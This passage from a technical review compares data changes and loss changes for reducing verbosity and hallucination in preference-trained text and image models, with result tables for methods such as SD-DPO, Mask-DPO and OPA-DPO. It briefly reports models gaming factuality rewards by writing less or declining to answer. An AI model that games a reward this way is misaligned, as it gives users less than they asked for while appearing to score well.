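That deficit may have arisen because the short answers lacked useful content or because GPT-4o favored longer answers for their length, which Bu and colleagues did not adjust the win rates for. The balanced model did much worse on prompts for which people had chosen the longer response, winning 20% and losing 56%. On the other prompts, it won 30% and lost 34%, while ODIN won 30% and lost 22%. A judge that simply favored length would probably have marked the balanced model down on both kinds of prompt, so missing content probably explains some of the deficit.

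*ODIN* proposes a stricter way to compare such methods, which is to vary the training settings and look at the judge's score and the response length together at each one. It reports that, on this comparison, its split reward model significantly improves the trained language model. Bu and colleagues compared only one checkpoint per method, all at the same training step and with the same penalty for moving away from the starting model. A stronger penalty might have kept the balanced model's responses nearer 200 tokens, so balancing does not necessarily shorten them to 125.

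### Letting the prompt decide how much length counts

Balancing and ODIN both aim for no relation between length and reward, whatever the question. Bu and colleagues think this is the mistake they share. "Explain to me like I'm five" invites a long answer, whereas a question about what makes garlic spicy needs only a short one. Their adaptive method therefore keeps the length head and lets the prompt set its weight:

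$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + w(x)\,\ell(x,y)$$

- $q(x,y)$ is the quality head's score, which training pushes towards zero correlation with length.
- $\ell(x,y)$ is the length head's score, which training pushes to rise with length.
- $w(x)$ is the output of a third head that judges from the prompt how much length should matter.

In an invented example, a long answer has a quality score of 1.0 and a length score of 2.0, and a short answer has 1.3 and 1.0. If the weight on length for that prompt is 0.5, the long answer scores higher overall, 2.0 to 1.8, but if the weight is zero, the short answer scores higher, 1.3 to 1.0. A weight of zero on every prompt leaves only the quality score, as in ODIN.

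The training loss has four parts. The main one is the usual reward-model loss on the combined score $r$. The second applies the same loss to each head separately, so that both learn from the labels. The third enforces the two correlations with length, and the fourth penalizes the two heads for using the same features of the shared network.

The adaptive reward model had the highest accuracy on WebGPT. The language model trained with it wrote 228 tokens on average, about halfway between the starting model and the model trained with the plain reward model. It beat the latter on 37% of 100 prompts and lost on 28%. Equally good models would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time.

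The method's advantage over the plain reward model was also inconsistent. Accuracy was 1.7 points higher on a set of Anthropic's dialogues but 1.7 points lower on technical questions from Stack Exchange. It was also 1.2 points lower with Llama-3-8B as the starting model and 0.3 points lower with Vicuna-13B. The method still beat both balancing and ODIN in all five tests.

To check that the weight adapts, Bu and colleagues used questions from forums on academia, cooking, baking and law. They compared the reward model's accuracy on pairs with a long chosen response and a short rejected one with its accuracy on pairs where the chosen response was short and the rejected one long. The adaptive model's dependence on length varied between forums in roughly the same way as the link between length and human ratings did.

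That test also shows a limit of the method. The weight comes from the same labels as everything else, so although the model can tell prompts apart, it has no independent way to tell useful length from padding. If people reward padding on legal questions, the model will learn to do the same.

Still, the accuracy gap between ODIN and the adaptive method was 5.3 points, while the gap between balancing and ODIN was only 1.2. A remedy's goal seems to have mattered more than whether it changes the data or the reward model. Balancing could also have a subtler goal, such as evening out lengths only on questions with short factual answers, but Bu and colleagues did not test a data-side version of their idea.

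### System prompts against length penalties

The strongest result in favor of data comes from iterative DPO, in which the model writes two responses to each new prompt, a labeller picks one, and DPO trains the model on the result. The cycle then repeats with fresh prompts. Any preference the labeller has for long answers can compound, because each new round starts from a model that already writes longer responses.

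*Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* changes how the model writes these responses. The method, PFP, works as follows:

1. GPT-4o reads pairs from UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4, and infers which features explain each choice. It picks from a list of 25, including conciseness, formal tone and depth.
2. A classifier learns to predict suitable features for new prompts. An adjustment keeps the overall mix of features the same as in the UltraFeedback pairs.
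3. A language model turns the features into system prompts, which are general instructions placed before the user's question. The model in training writes each of the two responses under a different system prompt.
4. The model's own implicit reward picks the winner, and ordinary DPO trains on the pair.

PFP is a data-side remedy because it does not change the loss. The experiment compared it with R-DPO, which adds a length term to the loss, and with a length penalty, which here lowers the labeller's score for each response before the labeller picks the winner. The penalty therefore changes the labels rather than the loss, so R-DPO is the only algorithmic remedy in the comparison.

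The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model after four rounds.

| Method | Length-controlled win rate | Average characters | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 13.13% | 1,709 | 6.53 |
| With length penalty | 12.19% | 1,689 | 6.60 |
| With R-DPO | 13.07% | 1,613 | 6.80 |
| PFP | 15.24% | 1,187 | 6.88 |

Answers were 31% shorter with PFP than with iterative DPO, 6% shorter with R-DPO, and 1% shorter with the penalty. PFP also scored highest on both quality tests.

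However, PFP differed from the other three runs in more than its system prompts. The others took their labels from a separate reward model and used $\beta = 0.01$, whereas PFP used the model's implicit reward and $\beta = 0.1$. PFP also started the iterative rounds with shorter answers, because it had already used system prompts in the initial round of DPO on UltraFeedback pairs that every run went through. After that initial round, its answers were 1,135 characters long, compared with 1,409 for the others, so 274 of the 426 characters that separated PFP from R-DPO at the end were already there.

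SPA is a fairer baseline for PFP, because PFP builds on it and both use the same kind of labeller and the same $\beta$. SPA's answers grew to 2,412 characters, and PFP's were roughly half as long. Nobody added R-DPO to SPA, so this comparison doesn't test PFP against a modified objective.

The reason for PFP's success is also less certain than its name suggests. When the researchers assigned features to prompts at random, answers averaged 1,211 characters, almost as short as with the full method. Matching the mix of features in the UltraFeedback pairs raised the win rate from 11.6% to 15.2% but did little to shorten answers. Most of the shortening must have come from other differences, such as the system prompts themselves and the shorter starting point.

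R-DPO may not have been tuned well either. The researchers tried only two strengths of its length term, and only in the first round. The stronger one produced longer answers than using no remedy (1,519 characters against 1,418), and they kept the weaker one for all four rounds. In earlier tests with ordinary DPO, R-DPO had shortened answers by up to 34%.

PFP's results also vary. A Llama-3.1-8B model trained with PFP gave slightly longer answers than one trained with ordinary DPO (1,082 characters against 1,046), although its length-controlled win rate was about five points higher.

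### One loss on plain and enhanced data

SimPO allows a different kind of comparison, between two versions of one model trained with the same loss on different data. Lu and colleagues trained Llama3-8B-Instruct with SimPO on ordinary UltraFeedback. They also tested the checkpoint SimPO's developers had released, which was trained on an augmented version of that dataset.

| | SimPO, plain UltraFeedback | SimPO, enhanced data |
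|---|---|---|
| Average tokens | 375 | 387 |
| Length-controlled win rate | 31.3% | 43.4% |
| Uncorrected win rate | 26.8% | 39.7% |
| Average of five accuracy benchmarks | 64.1% | 60.5% |
| IFEval (following explicit instructions) | 60.4% | 46.3% |

With plain UltraFeedback, replacing DPO with SimPO shortened answers by 47 tokens and raised the length-controlled win rate by 8 points. Moving to the enhanced data and the developers' settings added another 12 points but lengthened answers by 12 tokens, so on these figures only the switch to SimPO reduced verbosity.

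The 12-point gain cannot be credited to the data alone. Lu and colleagues used $\beta = 2.5$, whereas *SimPO* (2024) mentions that a value as high as 10 works better in some settings, including for this model. The same uncertainty applies to length. In another of Lu and colleagues' tests, changing $\beta$ alone moved this model's average by 103 tokens, so a 12-token difference could hide larger effects that cancel out. Separating the effects of the data and $\beta$ would require training with SimPO on plain data at the released checkpoint's settings. Training with DPO on the enhanced data would then show how much of the gain depends on the loss.

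The gain does not appear to come from padding. *SimPO* states that the method performs well without exploiting length bias, and both versions score higher after the length correction than before it, as one would expect from answers shorter than the baseline's. But the preferred version did worse on four of the five accuracy benchmarks, with the largest gap in instruction following. Lu and colleagues call this a "seesaw" and say their own version avoids it.

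### Broader comparisons of data and algorithms

The work of Bu and colleagues, the PFP experiment and the tests by Lu and colleagues all measure answer length. Three broader comparisons are often relevant to the choice between data and algorithm, but they rely mainly on benchmark scores, which can change even when verbosity does not.

The earliest comparison is *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), which compared the two methods on a wide range of datasets. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for training against a separate reward model. Raheja and Pochhi summarize the result as an 8% improvement from better data and a 2.5% improvement from using PPO instead of DPO. They conclude that the field may be optimizing the wrong variable.

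Those two numbers are hard to compare. The gain from better data depends on how bad the worse data was, and there is no natural way to equate a change of dataset with a change of algorithm. Switching to PPO also changes the training data, because PPO trains on the model's own new responses instead of a fixed set of pairs. Part of the 2.5% may therefore come from the data.

In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used the same algorithm, DPO, to train eight models on each of five open datasets. They averaged scores on 14 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding and instruction following. For a Llama-3.1-8B model, the averages ranged from 50.2% to 54.0% depending on the dataset. They then built a new mixture from all five datasets, selecting pairs by prompt quality, task type and a reward model's scores. Training on this mixture raised the average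 to 56.0% with 30% fewer pairs than the best single dataset.

Their selection keeps a pair only if the reward model scores the chosen response higher. In four of the datasets, 20% to 30% of pairs failed this check. Removing those pairs raised accuracy in a separate test, by 0.7 points on Llama and 0.4 on Qwen. But if the reward model tends to score long answers higher, the filter will discard many pairs in which the short answer was preferred, and accuracy benchmarks are unlikely to show that. The coding dataset also has pairs in which the code is functionally identical and the chosen version only adds commentary. Tests that run the code cannot detect whether a model has learned to comment too much.

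In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) varied both the preference data and the training objective. They built nine datasets with misleading patterns, such as correct answers that contain a date, and made two versions of each, one with the pattern in 10% of the pairs and one with it in 90%. They trained three Llama models on every version with three methods: DPO, imitation of the chosen responses, and KTO, which learns from separate labels of good and bad instead of pairs. None of the patterns involved length, and the study measured accuracy rather than verbosity.

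| Task and pattern | Imitation, 10% → 90% | KTO, 10% → 90% | DPO, 10% → 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, correct answers always between 1 and 5 | 54% → 64% | 80% → 75% | 79% → 78% |
| Questions about a document, correct answers always contain a date | 40% → 42% | 30% → 32% | 31% → 30% |
| Questions about a document, chosen response always "no answer" | 47% → 11% | 31% → 20% | 31% → 28% |

In most of these tests, the choice of method affected accuracy more than the share of misleading pairs did, whereas Raheja and Pochhi draw the opposite ranking from *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. The main exception is the dataset in which every chosen response was "no answer", where accuracy with imitation fell 36 points as the pattern became more common.

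DPO looks the most robust, since its average accuracy never fell by more than three points on any of the nine datasets. But on questions about documents, it scored between 30% and 31% in seven of eight conditions, even though the four datasets taught quite different things. This may be because DPO barely changed the models under the settings Shuieh and colleagues used. If so, the models avoided the misleading patterns by learning little from the data.

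## Which works better against false statements in text models?

A loss can correct for length without new information, because a program can count the words in a response. But ordinary preference pairs don't mark which sentences are false, so a new loss on the same pairs can't separate a wrong date from a right one. In recent tests, the remedies that helped most all added some judgement of factual accuracy, though in different parts of the training process.

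### When the rejected answer is also correct

Preference training can suppress facts a model has already learned. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 449 million tokens of synthetic text about the 265 articles in QuALITY, a reading-comprehension benchmark. The model then correctly answered 56.2% of the benchmark's four-way multiple-choice questions from memory, up from 41.2%. To raise this score further, they built 52,582 preference pairs. In each pair, the chosen response was a correct answer based on the source text, and the rejected response was the model's own answer to the same question.

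This recipe works if the model's own answers are wrong, but about two thirds of them were right. One question was how the last man on Earth reacts to the Chrysler Building. Both responses gave the correct option, with 76 words in the chosen response and 116 in the rejected one. DPO lowers the probability of the whole rejected response, so training on such a pair teaches the model to avoid a correct answer because of its wording.

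Their method, SD-DPO, handles these pairs in three steps:

1. A judge model scores each rejected response from 0 to 1 for factual accuracy. A score below 0.5 counts as a factual error.
2. Pairs with a factual error keep their labels. In the others, which differ only in style, the method inverts the preference.
3. The inverted pairs get a weight of $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of pairs with a factual error.

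The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SD}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{pairs}}\Big[-c\,\log\sigma(\hat r_w-\hat r_l)\;-\;(1-c)\,\frac{p}{1-p}\,\log\sigma(\hat r_l-\hat r_w)\Big]$$

where $c$ is 1 if the rejected response is wrong and 0 if it is correct.

Yamamoto and Kawahara illustrate the weight with five pairs, two with a factual error and three that differ only in style. Every pair pushes the model one unit towards the style of the chosen responses, and each pair with a factual error also pushes it one unit towards the correct facts. $p$ is 2/5, so the weight is 2/3. The table also shows two simpler treatments for comparison.

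| Treatment of the three style-only pairs | Total push on style | Total push on facts |
|---|---|---|
| Keep them (DPO) | 2 + 3 = 5 | 2 |
| Drop them | 2 | 2 |
| Invert them at full weight | 2 − 3 = −1 | 2 |
| Invert them with weight 2/3 (SD-DPO) | 2 − 2 = 0 | 2 |

The factual pairs also contain the style signal, so dropping the style-only pairs doesn't remove it. The cancellation is exact only for the average gradient at the start of training, and only if chosen and rejected responses differ in style by about the same amount in every pair.

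The style-only pairs are much like ties. Random labels on ties only shrink the bias that the other pairs create, whereas inversion is meant to cancel it, but random labels do not require the style difference to be constant. Yamamoto and Kawahara did not test random labels.

#### Results on questions from memory

The table compares models trained with five different losses on the same pairs at the same learning rate. IPO trains toward a fixed gap between the implicit rewards of the two responses instead of continually widening it. KTO uses a separate good or bad label for each response, and SamPO compares equal numbers of tokens from the two responses.

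| Training | Best accuracy | Accuracy at the end | Words per answer at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 56.21% | – | 28 |
| DPO | 56.01% | 54.64% | 15 |
| IPO | 55.68% | 45.98% | 19 |
| KTO | 56.05% | 54.47% | 2 |
| SamPO | 57.32% | 57.32% | 2 |
| SD-DPO | 59.17% | 57.98% | 382 |

DPO did slightly better in other runs. Its main reported figure, 56.45%, comes from a run that dropped most of the pairs whose rejected answer was correct. The best of nine combinations of filter and learning rate reached 56.79%. Filtering does not change the loss, so these runs also test changing only the data, which gained at most 0.6 points over no preference training.

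SD-DPO's best accuracy without the inversion was 55.82%. The full method scored 56.61% at the same learning rate, 0.8 points higher, and 59.17% at half that rate. At the lower rate, ordinary DPO on the same filtered pairs reached 56.13%, three points below SD-DPO, which is better evidence that the inversion matters.

Over three random seeds, SD-DPO's best accuracy averaged 58.55%, with a standard deviation of 1.75 points. The weakest run scored 56.57%, below SamPO's only run. Yamamoto and Kawahara also picked the best checkpoints using the test questions, which slightly inflates every method's score. SD-DPO probably works better than no preference training, but its lead over SamPO could be partly luck.

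The two methods also differed in answer length. SamPO's answers shrank to just "Answer: B", while SD-DPO's averaged about 200 words at its best checkpoint. By the end of training, 14% of SD-DPO's answers reached the length limit, often repeating one sentence. In this experiment, SD-DPO improved accuracy the most but made verbosity worse.

Some of those 200 words are reasoning, which the test prompt asked for before the answer and the other models mostly skipped. But if the style signal had cancelled throughout training, answers should have stayed near 28 words. Some of the accuracy gain may come from the model's habit of writing out what it remembers of the story before choosing an option, which is itself a change of style. Comparing the models with reasoning of equal length would show how much.

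#### Facts that change over time

The difference from DPO was larger on AToKE, a benchmark of facts with dates. For example, the footballer Brian Kidd played for Manchester United from 1967 to 1974 and then for Arsenal until 1976, so the right answer to a question about his club depends on the year asked about. Yamamoto and Kawahara trained three models on such facts and then applied each loss once.

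| Model | Rejected answers that were wrong | Accuracy before | After DPO | After SD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15% | 0.885 | 0.738 | 0.982 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13% | 0.844 | 0.485 | 0.890 |
| Gemma4-E2B | 73% | 0.684 | 0.673 | 0.916 |

DPO did the most damage where the rejected answers were usually correct and almost none where they were usually wrong. This supports the explanation that DPO suppressed knowledge along with style.

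### Is inversion inside a loss a change to the data?

The second term of the SD-DPO loss is the ordinary DPO loss for the same pair with its responses swapped, so the inversion counts as relabelling, which is a change to the data. A developer could also reproduce the weight in the data. In the five-pair example, storing each factual pair three times and each swapped pair twice gives the same balance under ordinary DPO.

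Yamamoto and Kawahara combined relabelling with changes to the objective. Their version weights pairs by the judge's confidence, adds a penalty if a correct rejected response becomes less likely than it was at the start, and leaves the end-of-response token out of the loss. Without that last change, models in early runs failed to end their responses. The 59.17% figure therefore reflects a combination of methods, mainly relabelling, much as Chaduvula and colleagues combine swapped labels with a margin. Training with ordinary DPO on the relabelled pairs would show what the labels achieve alone.

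### What question-answering accuracy leaves out

A multiple-choice score depends on one letter, so false statements in the other 200 words of an answer don't affect it. When SD-DPO chose the wrong option, its output was typically a coherent but false version of the story, stated with the same confidence. On AToKE, the judge accepted extra statements as long as they did not contradict the expected answer.

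TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, is closer to a test of hallucination. Llama's score fell from 52.5% to 44.4% during training on QuALITY text, and SD-DPO lowered it further to 41.8%. After training on AToKE facts, SD-DPO lowered the score by another 2 to 3 points on all three models. On Qwen3-8B, ordinary DPO raised it from 41.3% to 43.6%, while SD-DPO lowered it to 39.3%. SD-DPO helped models recall the facts they were trained on, but there is no sign that it reduced false statements in general.

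### How much the chosen responses matter

SD-DPO concentrates on rejected responses, whereas Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that the chosen ones largely determine the result. They assume that chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from two distributions, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$. The model that minimizes the DPO loss is then

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

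If $\beta$ is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the denominator cancels and the trained model reproduces the chosen responses. Making bad rejected responses worse changes little, because the ratio is already high for good responses.

One experiment used a reward model to sort five responses per prompt by quality, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different pairs of chosen and rejected responses. On UltraFeedback, when the worst response was always rejected, the TruthfulQA score rose from 56.1% to 62.2% as the chosen response improved from low quality to the best available. When the best response was always chosen, the score ranged from 58.6% to 62.2%, with no steady trend as the rejected response changed.

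A further test measured separately the effects of the chosen response's quality and the quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses. Improving the chosen responses while keeping the gap similar raised the length-controlled win rate by 7 to 9 points, while widening the gap with identical chosen responses raised it by about 1 point.

The effect on truthfulness was less consistent. On Open Assistant 2, which is about a ninth the size of UltraFeedback, every combination scored between 47.1% and 49.1% on TruthfulQA. Replacing some of UltraFeedback's rejected responses with the model's own raised the win rate by about 5 points but lowered the TruthfulQA score by about 2. "Quality" here means a reward model's score, which can reflect style as well as accuracy.

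The formula also explains why DPO failed on QuALITY even though every chosen answer was correct. If the rejected answers mostly contain the same facts, $\pi_w/\pi_l$ reflects little except style, so good chosen answers are not enough.

### Pairs ranked by factual accuracy

A more direct way to improve preference data is to rank responses by how many of their claims are true. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) describe two early examples in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. FactTune (2023) used automatic factuality scores to build preference pairs for DPO, with training questions from the same domain as the test. FLAME (2024) instead drew fact-seeking questions from a general dataset of conversations.

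Ranking whole responses still rewards any false sentence in the better one, like the wrong year in the Suez example. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, therefore labelled each sentence and left some sentences out of the implicit rewards:

$$\hat r_w=\beta\!\!\sum_{\text{true sentences } s}\!\!\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s\mid\cdot)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s\mid\cdot)},\qquad \hat r_l=\beta\!\!\sum_{\text{false sentences } s}\!\!\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s\mid\cdot)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s\mid\cdot)}$$

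The dot stands for the prompt and the preceding sentences. Training no longer promotes false sentences in the chosen response or penalizes true ones in the rejected response.

The experiments on Llama3.1-8B-Instruct varied the loss and the preference pairs separately. The table gives the share of sentences that an automatic annotator labeled free of hallucination and the share of atomic facts that were supported according to FActScore.

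| Source of the pairs | Loss | Annotator | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 49.2% | 19.4% |
| The model's own responses | DPO | 68.4% | 23.4% |
| The model's own responses | Masked DPO | 77.5% | 25.6% |
| Another model's responses | Masked DPO | 59.4% | 21.3% |
| The model's own, with a reference document for the chosen response | Masked DPO | 39.4% | 16.2% |

The annotator also labelled the training pairs, so FActScore is the more independent measure. The mask added 2 points on FActScore, while the source of the pairs made a difference of 4 to 9 points. The data therefore mattered more in this experiment, and even the mask relied on sentence labels that ordinary pairs lack.

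The last row is the most surprising. Training on responses written with a reference document left the model less accurate than no preference training at all, even though such responses should be more accurate. The model also wrote three times as many sentences as it did after training on its own unaided responses. It probably learned to include details that it could not get right without the document. This qualifies Pan and colleagues' conclusion, because improving the chosen response may not help if the model could not have written it unaided.

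Masked DPO also made the model say less on unfamiliar subjects. In biographies, which were not in the training data, the average number of false facts fell from 31.6 to 15.2, but the number of correct facts also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2.

### Ranked pairs against factuality rewards

Developers can check each new response during reinforcement learning and reward the model for accuracy, instead of building preference pairs in advance. This changes the reward formula, but it also adds factuality labels and on-policy responses, so it is not a purely algorithmic change. The fairest comparison is with DPO on pairs ranked by the same checker.

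Chen, Kulikov and colleagues made this comparison with VeriScore, which splits an answer into claims and searches the web for evidence. Their full reward is

$$R=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\,\mathbb{1}[\text{judge prefers the answer to the original model's}]$$

where $F$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ the total. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set how much detail and relevance count. The results are averages over six benchmarks.

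| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | Supported claims | Supported claims per answer | Win rate against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| DPO on ranked pairs | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Reward for accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Reward for accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Reward for accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

DPO and the rewards reached similar accuracy but differed most clearly in helpfulness, largely because of the relevance term, which had no counterpart in how the researchers selected the DPO pairs. Without that term, a model can score well by listing true but useless facts. In an early run, a model asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" replied that he was an immigration lawyer and then recited facts about immigration law. Rewarding detail encouraged more of such irrelevant facts.

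A model can also game these methods by writing less. More accurate responses tend to be shorter because they leave out false claims, so Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used only pairs whose lengths differed by no more than 10%. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a safeguard against the opposite problem, adding a penalty for excessive length to its factuality and general quality rewards.

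#### An all-or-nothing reward

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger advantage for rewards. Its reward is 1 if a checker finds no contradiction between the answer and retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. The paper compared this reward on Qwen3-8B with a VeriScore reward and with DPO on length-matched pairs ranked by VeriScore.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | Length-controlled win rate |
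|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7% |
| DPO on ranked pairs | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0% |
| VeriScore reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2% |
| All-or-nothing reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9% |

An all-or-nothing reward favours short answers, because each extra claim is another chance to lose it. When the penalty for moving away from the starting model was too weak, training produced brief, uninformative answers. With a suitable penalty, biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. In this rare case, one remedy reduced both verbosity and hallucination without an obvious loss of content.

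Part of the improvement on short questions came from the model declining to answer. It declined 55% of the questions in PopQA, a test of factual recall, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22% to 40%.

Chen, Asai and colleagues blame DPO's weaker results on its fixed pairs, in which even the chosen responses contain errors. Their comparison cannot separate the effect of fixed pairs from that of the algorithm, because only the reward methods used new responses during training. A fairer comparison would give DPO freshly generated and ranked pairs in each round.

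#### When labelled data wins

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, reached the opposite result with labelled examples instead of preference pairs. They checked each step of a model's reasoning against search results and marked it as reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrote the final answer to remove or soften claims that relied on unreliable steps, and they trained the model to imitate the marked reasoning and the new answer. Recall in the table is the number of supported claims as a percentage of the number typical for each benchmark, capped at 100%.

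| Training | Llama-3.1-8B: supported claims | Llama-3.1-8B: recall | Qwen3-8B: supported claims | Qwen3-8B: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 67.7% | 60.2% | 79.4% |
| VeriScore reward | 63.0% | 80.6% | 60.3% | 78.0% |
| All-or-nothing reward | 62.6% | 81.0% | 62.7% | 76.2% |
| Labelled examples | 70.4% | 79.0% | 70.8% | 73.1% |

The labelled examples raised accuracy by 8 to 11 points, while the rewards barely changed it. On three Qwen3 models, the full method also shortened final answers by 56% to 63%. Its labelled-example stage lowered recall by 1 to 6 points on those models, so most of the deleted text had not added correct claims.

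These results conflict with the earlier ones even where the model and the type of reward match. On biographies by Qwen3-8B, Chen, Asai and colleagues found that the all-or-nothing reward raised the share of true claims from 24% to 54%. Luo and colleagues found that the share went from 31% to 30%. The two groups used different training questions and different checking procedures, and each may have tuned its own method more carefully than its rival's. Until someone compares labelled data and a factuality reward using the same training questions and equal tuning, the evidence does not show which works better.

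## Which works better against hallucination in models that describe images?

A picture contains a limited set of objects, so a program can easily check which of the objects in a description are really there. Checking a biography is harder because it means searching for evidence on every claim. The easier check makes it easier to run ablations, experiments that remove one part of a method at a time. Ablations are needed because many methods change both the preference pairs and the loss. In most of these experiments, changing the preference data lowered hallucination by 10 points or more, while changing only the loss usually lowered it by less than 5.

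Two benchmarks recur:

- AMBER has 1,004 images with hand-annotated objects. Its hallucination rate (per description) and its errors per object are the two CHAIR measures. It also gives coverage, the share of annotated objects that the description mentions.
- Object HalBench uses 300 photographs of everyday scenes and reports the same two error rates, but not coverage.

Coverage helps show whether a model lowered its hallucination rate just by describing less. Unless stated otherwise, the results below are for LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model from 2023 that answers questions about images.

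### Better labels with ordinary DPO

Compagnoni, Caffagni and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization*, kept the DPO loss and changed only how they labelled the preference pairs. In their method, CHAIR-DPO, the model writes two answers about an image, and an object detector lists the objects in it. For each answer, they calculate the share of mentioned objects that are absent from the image, and the answer with the smaller share becomes the chosen response. They discarded pairs with equal shares, which removed nearly 90% of the data and left about 70,000 pairs.

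| Training | AMBER: hallucination rate | AMBER: errors per object | AMBER: coverage | Object HalBench: hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.0% | 7.6% | 51.7% | 47.4% |
| CHAIR-DPO, β = 0.5 | 18.4% | 3.8% | 48.7% | 20.1% |
| CHAIR-DPO, β = 0.3 | 16.2% | 3.2% | 47.4% | 13.1% |
| CHAIR-DPO, β = 0.2 | 14.7% | 3.0% | 46.6% | 8.6% |

Lowering $\beta$ reduced both hallucination and coverage. At $\beta = 0.2$, coverage was a tenth lower than before training. If the objects mentioned were still as likely to be absent from the image, mentioning a tenth fewer objects would lower the hallucination rate only from 35% to about 32%. Most of the improvement therefore came from naming the right objects, although the model may have done this partly by leaving out the objects it was least sure of.

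Other methods lose more coverage in reaching a low hallucination rate. In the same comparison, one called REVERSE had a rate of 10.2% but coverage of only 26.9%.

On this model, dropping the pairs with equal scores mostly traded coverage for accuracy. With those pairs left in and $\beta = 0.2$, the hallucination rate was 17.2% and coverage was 48.4%, close to the result of the full method at $\beta = 0.5$. The equal-score pairs had random labels, so they may have worked a little like ties and weakened a preference for listing fewer objects.

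One of the paper's examples shows a woman painting a wall. Training cut the description from 86 words to 52. It removed two imaginary people and an imaginary chair and added the woman's glasses, but it also removed a couch that the paper does not mark as an error. A sentence about how much she enjoys painting remained. The detector does not flag padding that names no objects, so these labels do little to reduce verbosity itself.

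### Corrections that the model would not have written

Both answers in a CHAIR-DPO pair come from the model itself, so training cannot correct an error that appears in both. A stronger model could rewrite the answer, but the model being trained might be very unlikely to produce the corrected text. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* that DPO struggles to teach such responses.

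Their theoretical reason is that DPO's exact solution only rescales the reference model's probabilities, so a response with zero probability can never gain any. Real language models never assign exactly zero, so in practice the difficulty comes from how DPO weights each pair. Its implicit reward measures how many times more likely a response has become, not how likely it is.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and a corrected sentence starts with a probability of $10^{-20}$. If training makes it $10^{12}$ times as likely, its implicit reward rises to 2.8. If the rejected sentence's probability stays the same, the pair's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.06, so training on the pair nearly stops. But the corrected sentence's probability is still only $10^{-8}$, so the model will almost never write it.

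OPA-DPO, short for on-policy alignment DPO, adds a stage before preference training:

1. The model describes an image.
2. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, scores each sentence and rewrites the wrong ones with as few changes as possible.
3. The model learns to imitate the corrected descriptions, together with good descriptions from an existing dataset.
4. Preference training starts from this new model, which also serves as the reference. The corrected and good descriptions are the chosen responses, and the model's original descriptions are the rejected ones.

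Yang and colleagues used 4,800 examples and tested the stages separately.

| Training | AMBER: hallucination rate | AMBER: coverage | Object HalBench: hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 51.6% | 55.7% |
| Imitation only | 23.2% | 52.8% | 28.0% |
| Preference training only | 22.6% | 48.0% | 23.0% |
| Imitation, then preference training | 11.6% | 47.9% | 13.0% |

Preference training alone gave results similar to earlier methods, such as mDPO, which had a hallucination rate of 24.5% on AMBER. Running the imitation stage before preference training cut the rate by nearly half without lowering coverage further. On the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, the rate fell from 27.5% to 12.8%, and coverage fell by two points. On the smaller model, the loss of coverage came entirely from preference training, since imitation alone slightly raised coverage.

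This stage changes the model so that the existing preference pairs become on-policy. It leaves the pairs and the loss the same, so it doesn't fit exactly into either class of remedy. The model also gets extra training on the corrections, which alone removed a third of the hallucinating descriptions. This makes it hard to separate the benefit of on-policy pairs from that of the extra training.

Yang and colleagues also measured how far training moved the model on 200 heavily corrected responses. The average divergence per token from the original model was 0.04 after DPO alone, 0.28 after imitation alone and 0.37 after both. This fits their explanation, but the imitation stage used a learning rate 20 times as high, which may partly explain why DPO moved the model so little.

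#### What the extra loss terms added

The loss in OPA-DPO has more parts than the loss in ordinary DPO. An image term trains the model to give a good description a higher probability with the real image than with a copy that has 30% of its pixels masked. An anchor term penalizes making good descriptions less likely than they were at the start of training. The loss also weights sentences according to GPT-4V's verdicts.

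| Version | AMBER: hallucination rate | AMBER: coverage | Descriptions that repeat without ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full loss | 11.6% | 47.9% | 0.6% |
| Without the image term | 15.4% | 50.7% | 15.7% |
| Without the anchor term | 13.2% | 45.6% | 6.7% |
| Without either term | 16.2% | 50.4% | 15.1% |
| Without sentence weights | 12.6% | 46.2% | 0.4% |

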